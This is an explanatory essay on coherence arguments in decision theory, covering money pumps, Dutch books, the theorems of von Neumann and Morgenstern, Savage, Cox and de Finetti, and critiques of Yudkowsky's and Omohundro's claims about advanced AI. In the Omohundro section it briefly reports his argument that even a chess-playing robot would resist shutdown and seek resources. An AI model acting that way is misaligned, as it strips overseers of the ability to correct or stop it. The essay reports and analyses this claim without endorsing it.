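# Coherence arguments, the theorems behind them, and the computational cost of full coherence

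## What is a coherence argument, and what do its authors admit it does not prove?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options. A coherence argument in this field starts from a failure that nearly everyone would recognise, such as paying for something and getting nothing back. It concludes that an agent that never fails in this way must choose as if it had a numerical scale of value and a set of probabilities. The mathematics goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied such arguments to machines in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), later gave them their best-known form. Both men expect a sufficiently capable AI to look as if it maximises expected utility, whatever its original design. But in *Coherent decisions imply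 consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) lists several things that his demonstrations do not prove.

### Preferences, utilities and sure losses

An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a program. It prefers one outcome to another if it would choose the first when free to pick either, and it is indifferent if either would do. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent need not feel or store these numbers. Multiplying them all by 9.2, or adding a million to each, doesn't change the agent's choices.

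The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent values an apple at 1 unit, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take an apple from the agent, flip a fair coin, and give the agent one orange for heads or three plums for tails. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Keeping the apple has a utility of 1, so an agent that maximises expected utility accepts.

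Here the agent could have reached the same answer without probabilities, because it values what it gets from either heads or tails more than an apple. Refusing would be a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is worse in no respect the agent cares about and better in at least one. We can recognize a dominated strategy even without knowing the agent's utilities. Suppose Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and finishes with five apples and an orange. If she had made no trades, she would have three more apples and the same number of oranges. She lost apples because she gave four for each orange she received but accepted only two and three for the oranges she traded away.

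A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept. A Dutch book, the counterpart for beliefs, is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose money however events turn out. For example, an agent that gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70% will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a coin lands heads and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands tails. The agent spends $1.30 and collects $1 whichever way the coin lands.

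Less obvious errors are open to the same treatment. Suppose an agent will buy or sell three kinds of $1 ticket:

- a ticket on event A, at $0.60;
- a ticket on event B at $0.70, with a refund if A does not happen;
- a ticket on A and B both happening, at $0.20.

No price looks foolish on its own. But a trader who sells the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten joint tickets from it makes $4 if A doesn't happen and $1 if A does, whether or not B happens. By the ordinary rule for conditional probability, the joint ticket should have cost $0.42 (0.6 × 0.7).

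Yudkowsky concedes that newcomers would find two assumptions of this betting set-up questionable: that the agent buys and sells at the same price, and that a dollar gained counts for exactly as much as a dollar lost. He offers Dutch books as shorthand for a longer story in which the agent merely prefers more apples to fewer. Even the version with apples assumes an agent that already multiplies its utilities by some sort of number. The betting argument determines how those numbers must add up, but he defers to a theorem on why there should be such numbers at all.

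### The pizza example

Yudkowsky's opening example needs no probabilities. A diner prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because each would have to be larger than the next and the last larger than the first. This alone shows only that the diner's preferences don't fit the mathematics. The trades are meant to show that the diner would also have a reason to object to them.

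A diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza. The cook offers to make it pineapple for a penny, and the diner, who prefers pineapple to mushroom, pays. Before the slice arrives, the cook offers to switch it to onion for free, and the diner accepts, preferring onion to pineapple. The cook then offers mushroom, also for free, and the diner accepts again, preferring mushroom to onion. The diner ends up with the original mushroom slice and is a penny poorer. Refusing every offer would have left the diner a penny richer and no worse off in any other way, so the diner has followed a dominated strategy.

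The example rests on two assumptions, which Yudkowsky addresses in footnotes. The first is that the preference for pineapple is strong enough to be worth a penny. If it is too weak, he suggests thinking of a stronger one, such as the wish not to have one's house burn down. The second is that the diner cares about the penny. For readers who ask why it matters which of two people holds a coin, he replaces the penny with the time spent moving slices around, which nobody gets back.

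Under these assumptions, the example shows that a diner who acts on circular preferences one offer at a time can lose something and gain nothing in return. It does not show which of the three preferences the diner should drop. Any of the six strict rankings of the three toppings would stop the loop, or any of thirteen rankings if ties count. The example also depends on a cook who makes these offers in this order and a diner who does not foresee the last one. A diner with the same circular tastes who looked ahead might decline to pay the penny.

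A more awkward gap is that the diner preferred what he or she got in every trade, so each trade was an improvement by the diner's own standards. Calling the result a loss requires comparing the end with the beginning and giving that comparison more weight than the three made along the way. Most people do this without hesitation, but it is a further assumption that an arbitrary machine would. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart, and that some possible entities may have no such preferences.

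The example also doesn't apply to a diner whose preferences aren't circular but who has never settled how onion compares with pineapple. That diner has no utility function over the toppings either, but loses no money to the cook if they decline to trade.

### Omohundro's version

Omohundro took up the argument while his company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that could understand and rewrite itself. He wanted to predict what such software would become. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a paper and conference talk, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement drives every design towards the "rational economic agent" of microeconomics textbooks. Such an agent keeps its goals in a utility function and its beliefs in a separate probability distribution, and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

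Omohundro said in the talk that the existing theory was not enough for him. Von Neumann and his successors had started from axioms they thought a rational agent must accept, but a machine produced by a complicated process of evolution has no obvious reason to obey them. Omohundro thought it would be much stronger to show that a machine loses something by breaking them. He therefore rebuilt the arguments around what he called vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. His example is someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore drives round the bay for ever. For uncertain events, the vulnerabilities are bets that a bookmaker wins whatever the outcome. The theorem, as he stated it, is that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave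 as a rational economic agent.

Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would search for its vulnerabilities in advance and have an incentive to repair each one it found. Evolution, by contrast, responds only to situations that actually occur. He gave the example of a male bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and came back to attack it every day for a month, a flaw that had never been selected against. His argument is a forecast about what machines will do to themselves, and it could be wrong even if the theorem is sound.

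Omohundro sometimes merged his own argument with the older ones. In September he presented the link with losses as his own reformulation of theories that began from axioms. About six weeks later, in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) attributed the same link to von Neumann, Anscombe and Aumann. He described their theorem as showing, in essence, that any agent that fails to act like a maximiser of expected utility is open to "resource loss with no benefit". The September description is more careful, and much of the later dispute over coherence arguments concerns the difference between the two.

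Omohundro (2008) built on the paper to argue that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources. He also came to stress how much computation full rationality would require. A slide in Self-Aware Systems' *Coopetition in biology economics and AI* (2009) is titled "Fully Rational Behavior is too expensive", and *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro 2013) estimates the number of steps needed. If a system can receive S different inputs and take A different actions at each of N moments, a straightforward calculation of the best action takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N steps. With ten inputs, ten actions and twenty moments, that is about 2 × 10^41. Real systems must therefore approximate full rationality, but he maintained that sufficiently powerful ones would still show the same drives. His forecast depends heavily on that claim,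 since by his own estimate no ordinary machine will satisfy the theorem exactly.

### Yudkowsky's essay and its admissions

Yudkowsky was using the argument in lectures before he wrote the essay. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford University on 5 May 2016, he used it to explain why his field describes future machines by their utility functions. The transcript, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as *AI Alignment*, contains a loop of cities (now with Uber fares), a hospital budget and a pair of gambles. All three return in the 2017 essay, which he wrote for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Most readers found the essay later, through a repost on the forum LessWrong, which LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* dates to 12 May 2019. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, in which the philosopher Adam Bales restates the argument for an academic audience, credits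 it to Omohundro's papers of 2007 and 2008 and to the repost, cited as "Yudkowsky, 2019".

The hospital example shows the kind of conclusion the essay draws. An administrator named Robert has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If no reallocation of the money would save more lives, an observer can find a price per life such that Robert funded the options below it and refused those above it, leaving aside options too large for his remaining budget. Robert may never have thought of a price. If he funded every option below $500,000 a life and refused every option above $600,000, with none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. The price is part of the observer's description of Robert, and the utility functions that Yudkowsky expects people to attribute to machines are likewise part of an observer's description.

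His bluntest admission is in footnote 6, where he calls his demonstrations "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and adds that no real mathematician would count anything in them as a proof. In the conclusion he repeats that they are not the professional theorems and names two that are. Cox's theorem concerns degrees of belief, and the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem concerns rules for acting on observations. Near the beginning he says that he does not know even 5% of the variants.

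Yudkowsky's most important admission for the argument concerns why an agent should multiply utilities by probabilities. He writes that, as far as he understands the matter, Wald's theorem justifies this, but that he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration.

Instead, he gives a money pump based on the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in people's choices between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is just the first pair with a coin flip in front of it. So such a person will pay a penny before the flip to switch to the $5 million gamble and, if the coin allows the game to go ahead, another penny to switch back. This shows that people with one particular pattern of choice can lose money, but a general theorem would have to cover every pattern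 that fails to fit expected utility.

In a brief passage on computation, he writes that "perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute" in complicated problems, because there are too many possibilities to consider. But if a powerful machine goes in circles only because avoiding them is too hard to compute, he adds, humans may be unable to see the circles either, and it may make sense for them to treat the machine as coherent.

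He still recommends expected utility as the one obvious candidate for an "interim answer" about how advanced machines will look. He bases this recommendation on the number of theorems that he thinks support the same conclusion, so his demonstrations are only as good as those theorems. John Wentworth, a researcher who nominated the essay for LessWrong's annual review, called it the canonical reference on its subject but also wrote that it had major problems and missing pieces. The philosopher Elliott Thornley went much further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that no such theorems exist.

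### Three claims that can fail separately

The essay conflates three claims that need different kinds of evidence. One is that real theorems support the demonstrations, so that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must have the probabilities and utilities Yudkowsky describes. Checking this claim means examining the theorems and their assumptions. A theorem that assumes orderly preferences cannot show that disorderly ones lead to dominated strategies.

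Yudkowsky also says that full coherence is beyond any real computer. His sentence contains both "impossible" and "too expensive", which mean different things in the theory of computation: no program can solve some problems, however long it runs, while others are solvable but would take longer than anyone can wait. If he is right in either sense, the theorems could all be correct without describing any machine that anyone will build.

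The remaining claim is that a machine that falls short of coherence can still look coherent to us. Yudkowsky says only that this "may be" so. Arbital's companion page, *Coherence theorems*, makes the stronger claim that an AI that doesn't visibly run in circles "will probably look to us" as if it had consistent utilities and beliefs. Both versions depend on the observer being unable to find the flaw, and finding one flaw can be much easier than avoiding every flaw in advance. The diner who never noticed that his own tastes were circular could easily follow the cook's three offers once somebody wrote them down.

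## What do the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Cox prove?

Yudkowsky cites the theorems of Cox and Wald as real coherence theorems. He never mentions the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which most of his critics discuss, or that of the statistician Leonard Savage, which one reader thought he should have used instead. Both are representation theorems, which prove that preferences obeying certain axioms fit the maximisation of some quantity. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that such a theorem runs in two directions. An agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms, as one would expect. More surprisingly, an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms, for whatever reason, chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

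### Four axioms and a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. Write X ≿ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X, and pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Thornley sets out the four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems*:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. In symbols, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
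- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same odds, does not change which one the agent prefers. If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. There are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

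The diner with circular tastes in pizza breaks transitivity, and the Allais pattern breaks independence. Suppose an agent prefers two apples to one apple, and one apple to death. Continuity requires it to accept some risk of death, however tiny, to get the second apple. An agent that refuses every such risk may still have an orderly ranking, but no real-valued utility function fits it.

The proof builds the utility function from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent likes an orange best, then an apple, then a plum. The proof assigns the orange a utility of 1 and the plum 0. To find the apple's utility, it considers a choice between an apple for certain and a lottery that gives an orange with probability p and a plum otherwise. Suppose the agent takes the lottery at p = 0.9 and the apple at p = 0.1. Completeness and continuity guarantee that it is indifferent at some value of p in between,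 and independence guarantees that there is only one such value. If that value is 1/3, the apple has a utility of 1/3.

We can also use these numbers to predict choices the agent has not yet made. For example, the agent might have to choose between a coin flip for an apple or a plum and a gamble with a 25% chance of an orange and a 75% chance of a plum. The agent is indifferent between an apple and a 1/3 chance of an orange, so independence lets us swap one for the other inside the coin flip. The flip is then as good as a 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 chance of an orange, which is worse than a 25% chance. The agent therefore prefers the second gamble, which also has the higher expected utility (1/4 rather than 1/6).

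In Yudkowsky's example the orange, apple and plum had utilities of 2, 1 and 0.5. This is the same function on a different scale, since multiplying 1, 1/3 and 0 by 1.5 and adding 0.5 gives 2, 1 and 0.5. The axioms fix the utility function except for its unit and its zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature. It is therefore meaningless to say that the agent likes an orange twice as much as an apple, but the apple does lie a third of the way from the plum to the orange on every permitted scale. Squaring 2, 1 and 0.5 would keep the fruits in order but move the point of indifference from 1/3 to 1/5, so the result would describe an agent with different preferences.

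### Where Savage gets the probabilities

Assuming known probabilities is more reasonable for a roulette wheel than for a war or an election, so in 1954 Savage set out to derive probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. His theory has states of the world, which the agent can't influence, and outcomes, which the agent cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) explains that Savage thought a rational agent should be able to compare any two acts, including ones nobody could perform, such as one that leaves you dry if it rains and soaked if it's sunny.

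Probabilities come from bets. If an agent would rather win a prize in the event of rain than win the same prize in the event of snow, Savage took it to think rain more likely. He needed several axioms, usually numbered P1 to P7, to make this work:

- P1 is completeness and transitivity, applied to acts.
- P2 makes the agent ignore any states in which two acts have the same outcome when it chooses between them.
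- P3 keeps its ranking of outcomes the same whichever event brings them about.
- P4 keeps its choice of which event to bet on the same whatever the prize, so an agent can't prefer to bet on rain for $10 and on snow for $100.
- P5 requires that it prefer at least one outcome to another.

Together these order events from less to more likely, and P6 makes it possible to assign them numbers. It requires that, whenever the agent strictly prefers one act to another, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing what either act yields in that event would not reverse the preference. The agent can then divide the states into as many equally likely events as a measurement requires. Suppose it has ten such events. If it would rather bet on rain than on three of them combined, but would rather bet on four of them combined than on rain, its probability for rain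 is between 0.3 and 0.4. A hundred events would narrow the range further. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* describes the rest of the proof, in which Savage uses the probabilities to show that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms hold, then uses their result to get the utilities. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

According to *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), Savage's theorem proves that exactly one probability function fits the agent's preferences, together with a utility function that has upper and lower limits. The axioms don't require the probabilities to be sensible, so an agent that is 99% sure the Moon will fall tomorrow can satisfy all seven.

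In the theory that the mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, the agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take an umbrella", instead of treating states, acts and outcomes separately. It ranks them by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The agent no longer has to rank impossible acts, and the theory allows its actions to affect how likely other things are.

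In exchange, the preferences usually don't determine a unique set of probabilities. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 50% and a value of +1, and dry weather a value of −1. The same preferences also fit a 60% probability of rain, with a value of about +0.83 for rain and −1.25 for dry weather. Multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + 0.2v, where v is its value, and dividing its value by the same number converts the first description into the second. The ranking of propositions stays the same as long as nothing has a value of −5 or lower. In this theory, only an agent whose values have neither an upper nor a lower limit has a single probability function.

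In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran groups Savage and Jeffrey as the orthodox view because both treat preference as the fundamental concept. The physicist Richard Cox did not use preferences at all.

### Cox's theorem and Halpern's twelve points

In 1946 Cox tried to derive the rules of probability from common sense about belief. He wrote an agent's degree of belief in V, supposing U, as a single real number, here Bel(V|U). He then made two main assumptions:

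- The belief that V is false depends only on the belief that V is true: Bel(not V|U) = S(Bel(V|U)) for some function S.
- The belief that V and V′ are both true depends only on the belief in V and the belief in V′ supposing V: Bel(V and V′|U) = F(Bel(V′|V and U), Bel(V|U)) for some function F.

For ordinary probabilities, S(x) is 1 − x and F(x, y) is x times y. Cox allowed many other functions, as long as they could be differentiated twice. He concluded that some continuous rescaling would always turn Bel into a probability. For example, if an agent reported the square of every probability, giving 0.09 to something 30% likely, taking square roots would recover the probabilities.

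*A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, showed that this conclusion can fail when there are only finitely many possibilities. Halpern's example has twelve possibilities, in four groups of three, and gives each a weight. The agent's beliefs are the ordinary probabilities that follow from these weights, except that whenever the agent is considering all three members of the last group, it shifts a tiny amount of weight, δ, from the first member to the second. Each group then fixes one value of F. For example, the first group has weights of 3, 2 and 6. The agent's belief in the first member is 3/5 given that one of the first two is true. Its belief that one of the first two is true is 5/11 given that one of the three is true. Its belief in the first member is 3/11 given only that one of the three is true, so F must combine 3/5 and 5/11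 to give 3/11.

| Weights in the group | Value of F that the beliefs require |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 (each × 10^4) | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 (each × 10^8) | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 (each × 10^18) | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

The numbers 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 can be combined in two ways. Starting with the last two gives F(3/5, 5/19), which is (3 − δ)/19. Starting with the first two gives F(3/11, 11/19), which is 3/19. Multiplication gives the same result however the numbers are grouped, and so does any rescaled version of it, so no rescaling can turn these beliefs into probabilities. Halpern also proved that F can be infinitely differentiable here, so requiring more smoothness would not fix the theorem.

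The trader from the earlier ticket example could make money from this agent, because the agent's belief in the first member of the last group differs slightly from the product of the two beliefs that should determine it, just as the joint ticket's price differed from 0.6 × 0.7. A betting argument would therefore rule out an error that Cox's two assumptions and his smoothness condition allow.

Cox's proof needs F to be associative, meaning that F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). His two main assumptions guarantee this only for numbers that occur as the agent's actual beliefs, and with twelve possibilities there are finitely many of those. Halpern at first wrote that Cox had overlooked this gap, but withdrew the charge in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* after Paul Snow pointed out that Cox had explicitly assumed associativity for all numbers. Halpern thought this assumption made matters worse, because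 associativity and smoothness alone already make F a rescaled form of multiplication.

Several repairs work. In 1994 the mathematician Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof with an extra assumption: for any three numbers between 0 and 1, the agent must have a chain of beliefs as close to them as one likes. This requires infinitely many possibilities. Halpern offered three alternatives:

- assume that F is associative everywhere and that S obeys two equations everywhere, one of which he found hard to see as natural;
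- add endless irrelevant events, such as tosses of a fair coin, to the agent's world;
- require the same F and S to work across infinitely many separate problems, each of which may be finite.

Halpern added that every version of Cox's theorem he knew of ruled out beliefs that come in only finitely many degrees. A computer that stores each belief in a fixed number of bits has beliefs of this kind. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) mentions later variants by Knuth and Skilling for finite domains. Halpern did not think the problems he raised were a reason to abandon probability, which has other justifications. He conjectured that any beliefs satisfying Cox's original assumptions would at least be close to probabilities.

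### No theorem here is about losing anything

None of these theorems has a conclusion about loss, as Thornley stresses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent with incomplete preferences does not maximise expected utility, but not that it will ever pay for something and get nothing back. For example, the diner who has never compared onion with pineapple has incomplete preferences but loses no money.

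Ideas about domination appear in Savage's theorem as an axiom or as a reason for accepting axioms. Some authors call P7 "Dominance", and Baccelli and Hartmann point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage introduced the sure-thing principle as an informal dominance condition to motivate P2 and P3. But he did not prove that an agent who breaks an axiom will choose a dominated act.

Anyone who uses these theorems has to defend the axioms separately. Savage asked his readers to consider his axioms and agree that they were rational. Money-pump arguments try instead to show that someone who violates the axioms can be led to lose money. Cox relied on common sense about how beliefs combine, but he also assumed that a number can represent the strength of any belief. Halpern notes that this makes any two beliefs comparable, which is another form of completeness.

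### Savage or Wald?

One commenter on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argued that Yudkowsky chose the wrong theorem in relying on Wald's complete class theorem. Wald's theorem does concern dominated rules, but the commenter objected that it assumes real numbers and seems to presuppose probability, so it can't explain where probabilities come from. Savage starts with a ranking of acts and derives the numbers from it.

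In an earlier exchange with the same commenter, Yudkowsky had answered that Savage's theorem would convince only people who already thought preferences should form a complete ordering, whereas coherence theorems are relevant to anyone who would rather have more apples. The commenter disagreed, and thought that wanting more apples is a stronger assumption than completeness when the only question is how many apples to have, because it already puts every option in order. It settles very little about preferences in general.

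The commenter is right about the origin of the numbers and about the apples. But Yudkowsky wanted a theorem that would give an agent a reason to care about being incoherent. Savage's theorem doesn't do this, because it assumes P1 and so gives an agent that rejects P1 no reason to accept it.

In his review of Yudkowsky's essay, Wentworth complained that critics who know only von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem criticize the wrong one, and that Savage's and Wald's theorems are the important ones. One of the critics he had in mind was Said Achmiz, who had objected that Yudkowsky defends transitivity and independence but not completeness and continuity, the two axioms Achmiz found most suspect. Using Savage's theorem instead doesn't answer this objection, because Savage's axiom P1 includes completeness and his P6 plays much the same role as continuity.

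### Can Savage's axioms permit a sure loss?

Yudkowsky claims that incoherent agents choose dominated strategies. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a LessWrong post of 21 April 2026 with proofs co-written by Jingni Yang, asks whether an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms can still choose one.

The post adds a condition called Strict Dominance. If one act does at least as well as another in every state, and better throughout some event the agent gives positive probability, the agent must strictly prefer it. The theorem is that no preferences can satisfy P1 to P7 and Strict Dominance when the states are countably infinite (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and the outcomes are all the real numbers in some interval. The post extends this to larger sets of states by assuming the axiom of constructibility, an optional axiom of set theory.

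The proof holds for numbered states, as an example shows. One act pays $1 in every state, and another pays $1 plus 1/n dollars in state n, so it pays $2 in state 1 and $1.50 in state 2. The second act is better in every state. But Savage's axioms give each individual state a probability of zero, because P6 requires that any event of positive probability can be divided into less likely parts, and a single state can't be divided. Any finite number of states together then has probability zero. The agent can therefore ignore the first thousand states, after which the second act pays less than a tenth of a cent extra. The same is true of any larger finite number, with a still smaller extra payment. If utility doesn't jump just above $1, the extra expected utility is smaller than any positive number, so it is zero and the agent is indifferent between the acts. If utility does jump there, the example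 works with some other sum in place of $1, because a utility function that rises with money can have only countably many jumps. P7 doesn't rule this out, because it forbids the agent to prefer the worse act but allows indifference.

The example depends on states that each have probability zero but together have probability one. Savage's probabilities allow this because they are only finitely additive, which means the probabilities of separate events must add up only when there are finitely many events. Most modern probability theory uses countable additivity, which extends the rule to infinite lists of events and makes the example impossible. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Savage knew of no argument that required countable additivity, and Villegas showed in 1964 how to obtain it with one more condition. When a reader of the post raised this, its author agreed that the theorem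 does not apply to Villegas's version, which drops Savage's requirement that every set of states have a probability.

The result for larger sets of states is less secure because it assumes constructibility, which is not one of the standard axioms of set theory. Without that assumption, as far as anyone knows, a countably additive probability could be defined on every subset of some large set of states, and the construction would fail for that set.

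According to the post, Peter Wakker (1993) and Maxwell Stinchcombe (1997) gave earlier examples, but the proof that every preference satisfying Savage's axioms has the flaw is new. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, an abstract that appears to describe the same result, says it would not hold under countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom, or a restriction on the acts, outcomes or states. Wakker had already shown that strict dominance still holds among acts with finitely many different payoffs.

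The theorem therefore has little direct bearing on machines, and the post calls its implications for AI speculative. An agent that gave up the better act for nothing would lose money in every state. But for any positive sum, however small, it would assign probability 1 to losing less than that. If money comes in whole cents, the example can't be set up, because an act can't pay an extra 1/n dollars once n is more than 100.

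## Which theorems start from avoiding a sure loss?

Three well-known results start from the requirement that an agent avoid a sure loss, rather than from axioms about its preferences. They concern the rates at which an agent trades goods, the prices it puts on bets, and the rules it uses to act on its observations. Their proofs all use the same piece of geometry.

A set of points is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points (a disc is convex, but a ring is not). If two convex sets in a plane have no point in common, a straight line can always separate them. In three dimensions the divider is a flat plane, and in higher dimensions mathematicians call it a separating hyperplane. In the simplest case, one set contains everything the agent can end up with and the other contains the losses it wants to avoid. The slope of the dividing line then gives the exchange rates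 or probabilities.

### Alice's trades as arrows

Alice, in Yudkowsky's fruit example, made three trades and finished three apples short. We can write each trade as a change in (apples, oranges):

- (−8, +2)
- (+2, −1)
- (+3, −1)

The three trades add up to (−3, 0). No fixed positive values for apples and oranges can explain all three. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples, the second only if it is worth at most two, and the third only if it is worth at most three.

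The general theorem is that, for any finite list of trades, either there are positive prices at which no trade on the list is a loss, or some combination of the trades gives up some good and gains nothing, but not both.

We can see why by drawing each trade as an arrow from the centre of a graph, with apples running across and oranges running up. Combining the trades in all possible amounts fills a wedge, and pure losses fill the lower left quarter. If the wedge contains no pure loss, a line through the centre separates the two. Its slope gives the prices, because every point on the line is a swap at exactly the going rate. The list is finite, so the wedge includes its edges, and we can tilt the line if necessary to make both prices positive. If the wedge contains a pure loss, no positive prices can value every trade at zero or more, because every combination of the trades would also be worth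 at least zero, and a pure loss is worth less than that. Alice's wedge covers the whole lower left quarter.

The same argument works for any number of goods. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at 0.5 apples and a strawberry at 0.1 apples. She would give four strawberries for a plum, but she would not give forty strawberries for an orange and an apple.

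The theorem assumes that Alice wants fruit. If she has to clear out a cupboard, and values each apple at −1 and each orange at −3.5, her three trades gain her 1, 1.5 and 0.5. An observer who doesn't know whether she wants fruit can't tell whether she made a mistake.

It also assumes that she can make part of a trade. Suppose she had made only the first and third trades, going from eight apples and one orange to three apples and two oranges. No positive prices fit both trades, yet skipping either trade, or both, would have left her with less of one fruit. She could have done better only by making part of a trade. For example, half of the first trade alone would have left her with four apples and two oranges.

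This shorter series of trades also fits a sensible utility function if Alice values an apple more when she has none. Each trade would then be an improvement when she made it, and her only mistake would be failing to plan ahead. Requiring fixed exchange rates is therefore stronger than requiring a utility function.

### De Finetti's theorem about bets

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti applied the idea of a sure loss to beliefs. According to *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2006), he used gambles to motivate the concepts of probability and expectation. In his set-up, an agent names a price for each bet and agrees to buy or sell any amount of it at that price.

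The economists Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, give a modern form of the theorem for finitely many states of the world. If no combination of purchases and sales of bets loses money in every state, there is a single set of probabilities under which each bet's price equals its expected payoff.

The agent in the earlier coin example pays $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 on heads and $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 on tails. Buying the heads ticket gains it $0.40 if the coin lands heads and loses it $0.60 otherwise, which we can write as (0.4, −0.6), with the result for heads first. The tails ticket gives (−0.7, 0.3). Together they give (−0.3, −0.3), a loss of 30 cents either way. If we draw the two tickets' results as arrows on a graph, they point along different lines. Since the agent will buy or sell any amount of either ticket, combinations of the arrows can reach every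 point in the plane, including all the sure losses.

If the price of the tails ticket falls to $0.40, its arrow becomes (−0.4, 0.6), exactly opposite to the arrow for heads. Every combination of bets then lies on a single line through the centre, and this line never enters the quarter where both results are losses. Every point (x, y) on the line satisfies 0.6x + 0.4y = 0. The coefficients 0.6 and 0.4, which come from the line's slope, are the probabilities of heads and tails.

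With more states, the agent's possible results form a flat surface through the centre. If this surface does not meet the region of sure losses, a hyperplane separates the two. The agent can reverse any result by swapping purchases for sales, so all its results must lie in the hyperplane. The hyperplane gives each state a weight. No weight can be negative, because the region of sure losses includes arbitrarily large losses in any one state. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities.

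The converse is easier to prove. If every price is an expected payoff under the same probabilities, every combination of bets has an expected gain of zero, so none can lose money in every state. Without the converse, an agent might be open to a Dutch book whatever prices it named, and it would gain nothing by making them coherent.

Yudkowsky's demonstration shows only what an agent's weights must add up to. For example, an agent whose weights for all the possible outcomes add up to only 0.9 would refuse to trade one apple for a guaranteed 1.1. De Finetti's theorem also shows why the agent has weights at all, provided it has a single price for each bet.

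Checking prices two at a time can miss a sure loss. Suppose an agent prices a $1 ticket on each of three horses at $0.40, and one of the three must win. Any two of these prices are consistent with probabilities of 0.4 for those two horses and 0.2 for the third, but a person who buys all three tickets pays $1.20 to collect $1. Gilboa and Samuelson note that pairwise checks suffice when there are only two states.

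### The same theorem in finance

*The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions* (2023) describes de Finetti as the precursor of modern arbitrage theory because he was the first to connect a sure gain with a fair price. An arbitrage is a riskless profit that costs nothing to set up. In the 1970s the economist Stephen Ross and others developed the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. By this theorem, a market has no arbitrage if and only if there is a set of probabilities under which each asset's price equals its expected payoff, after allowing for interest.

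Finance theorists usually start from a market without arbitrage and derive these probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson instead use the theorem to test whether a person's stated values could come from any single set of beliefs.

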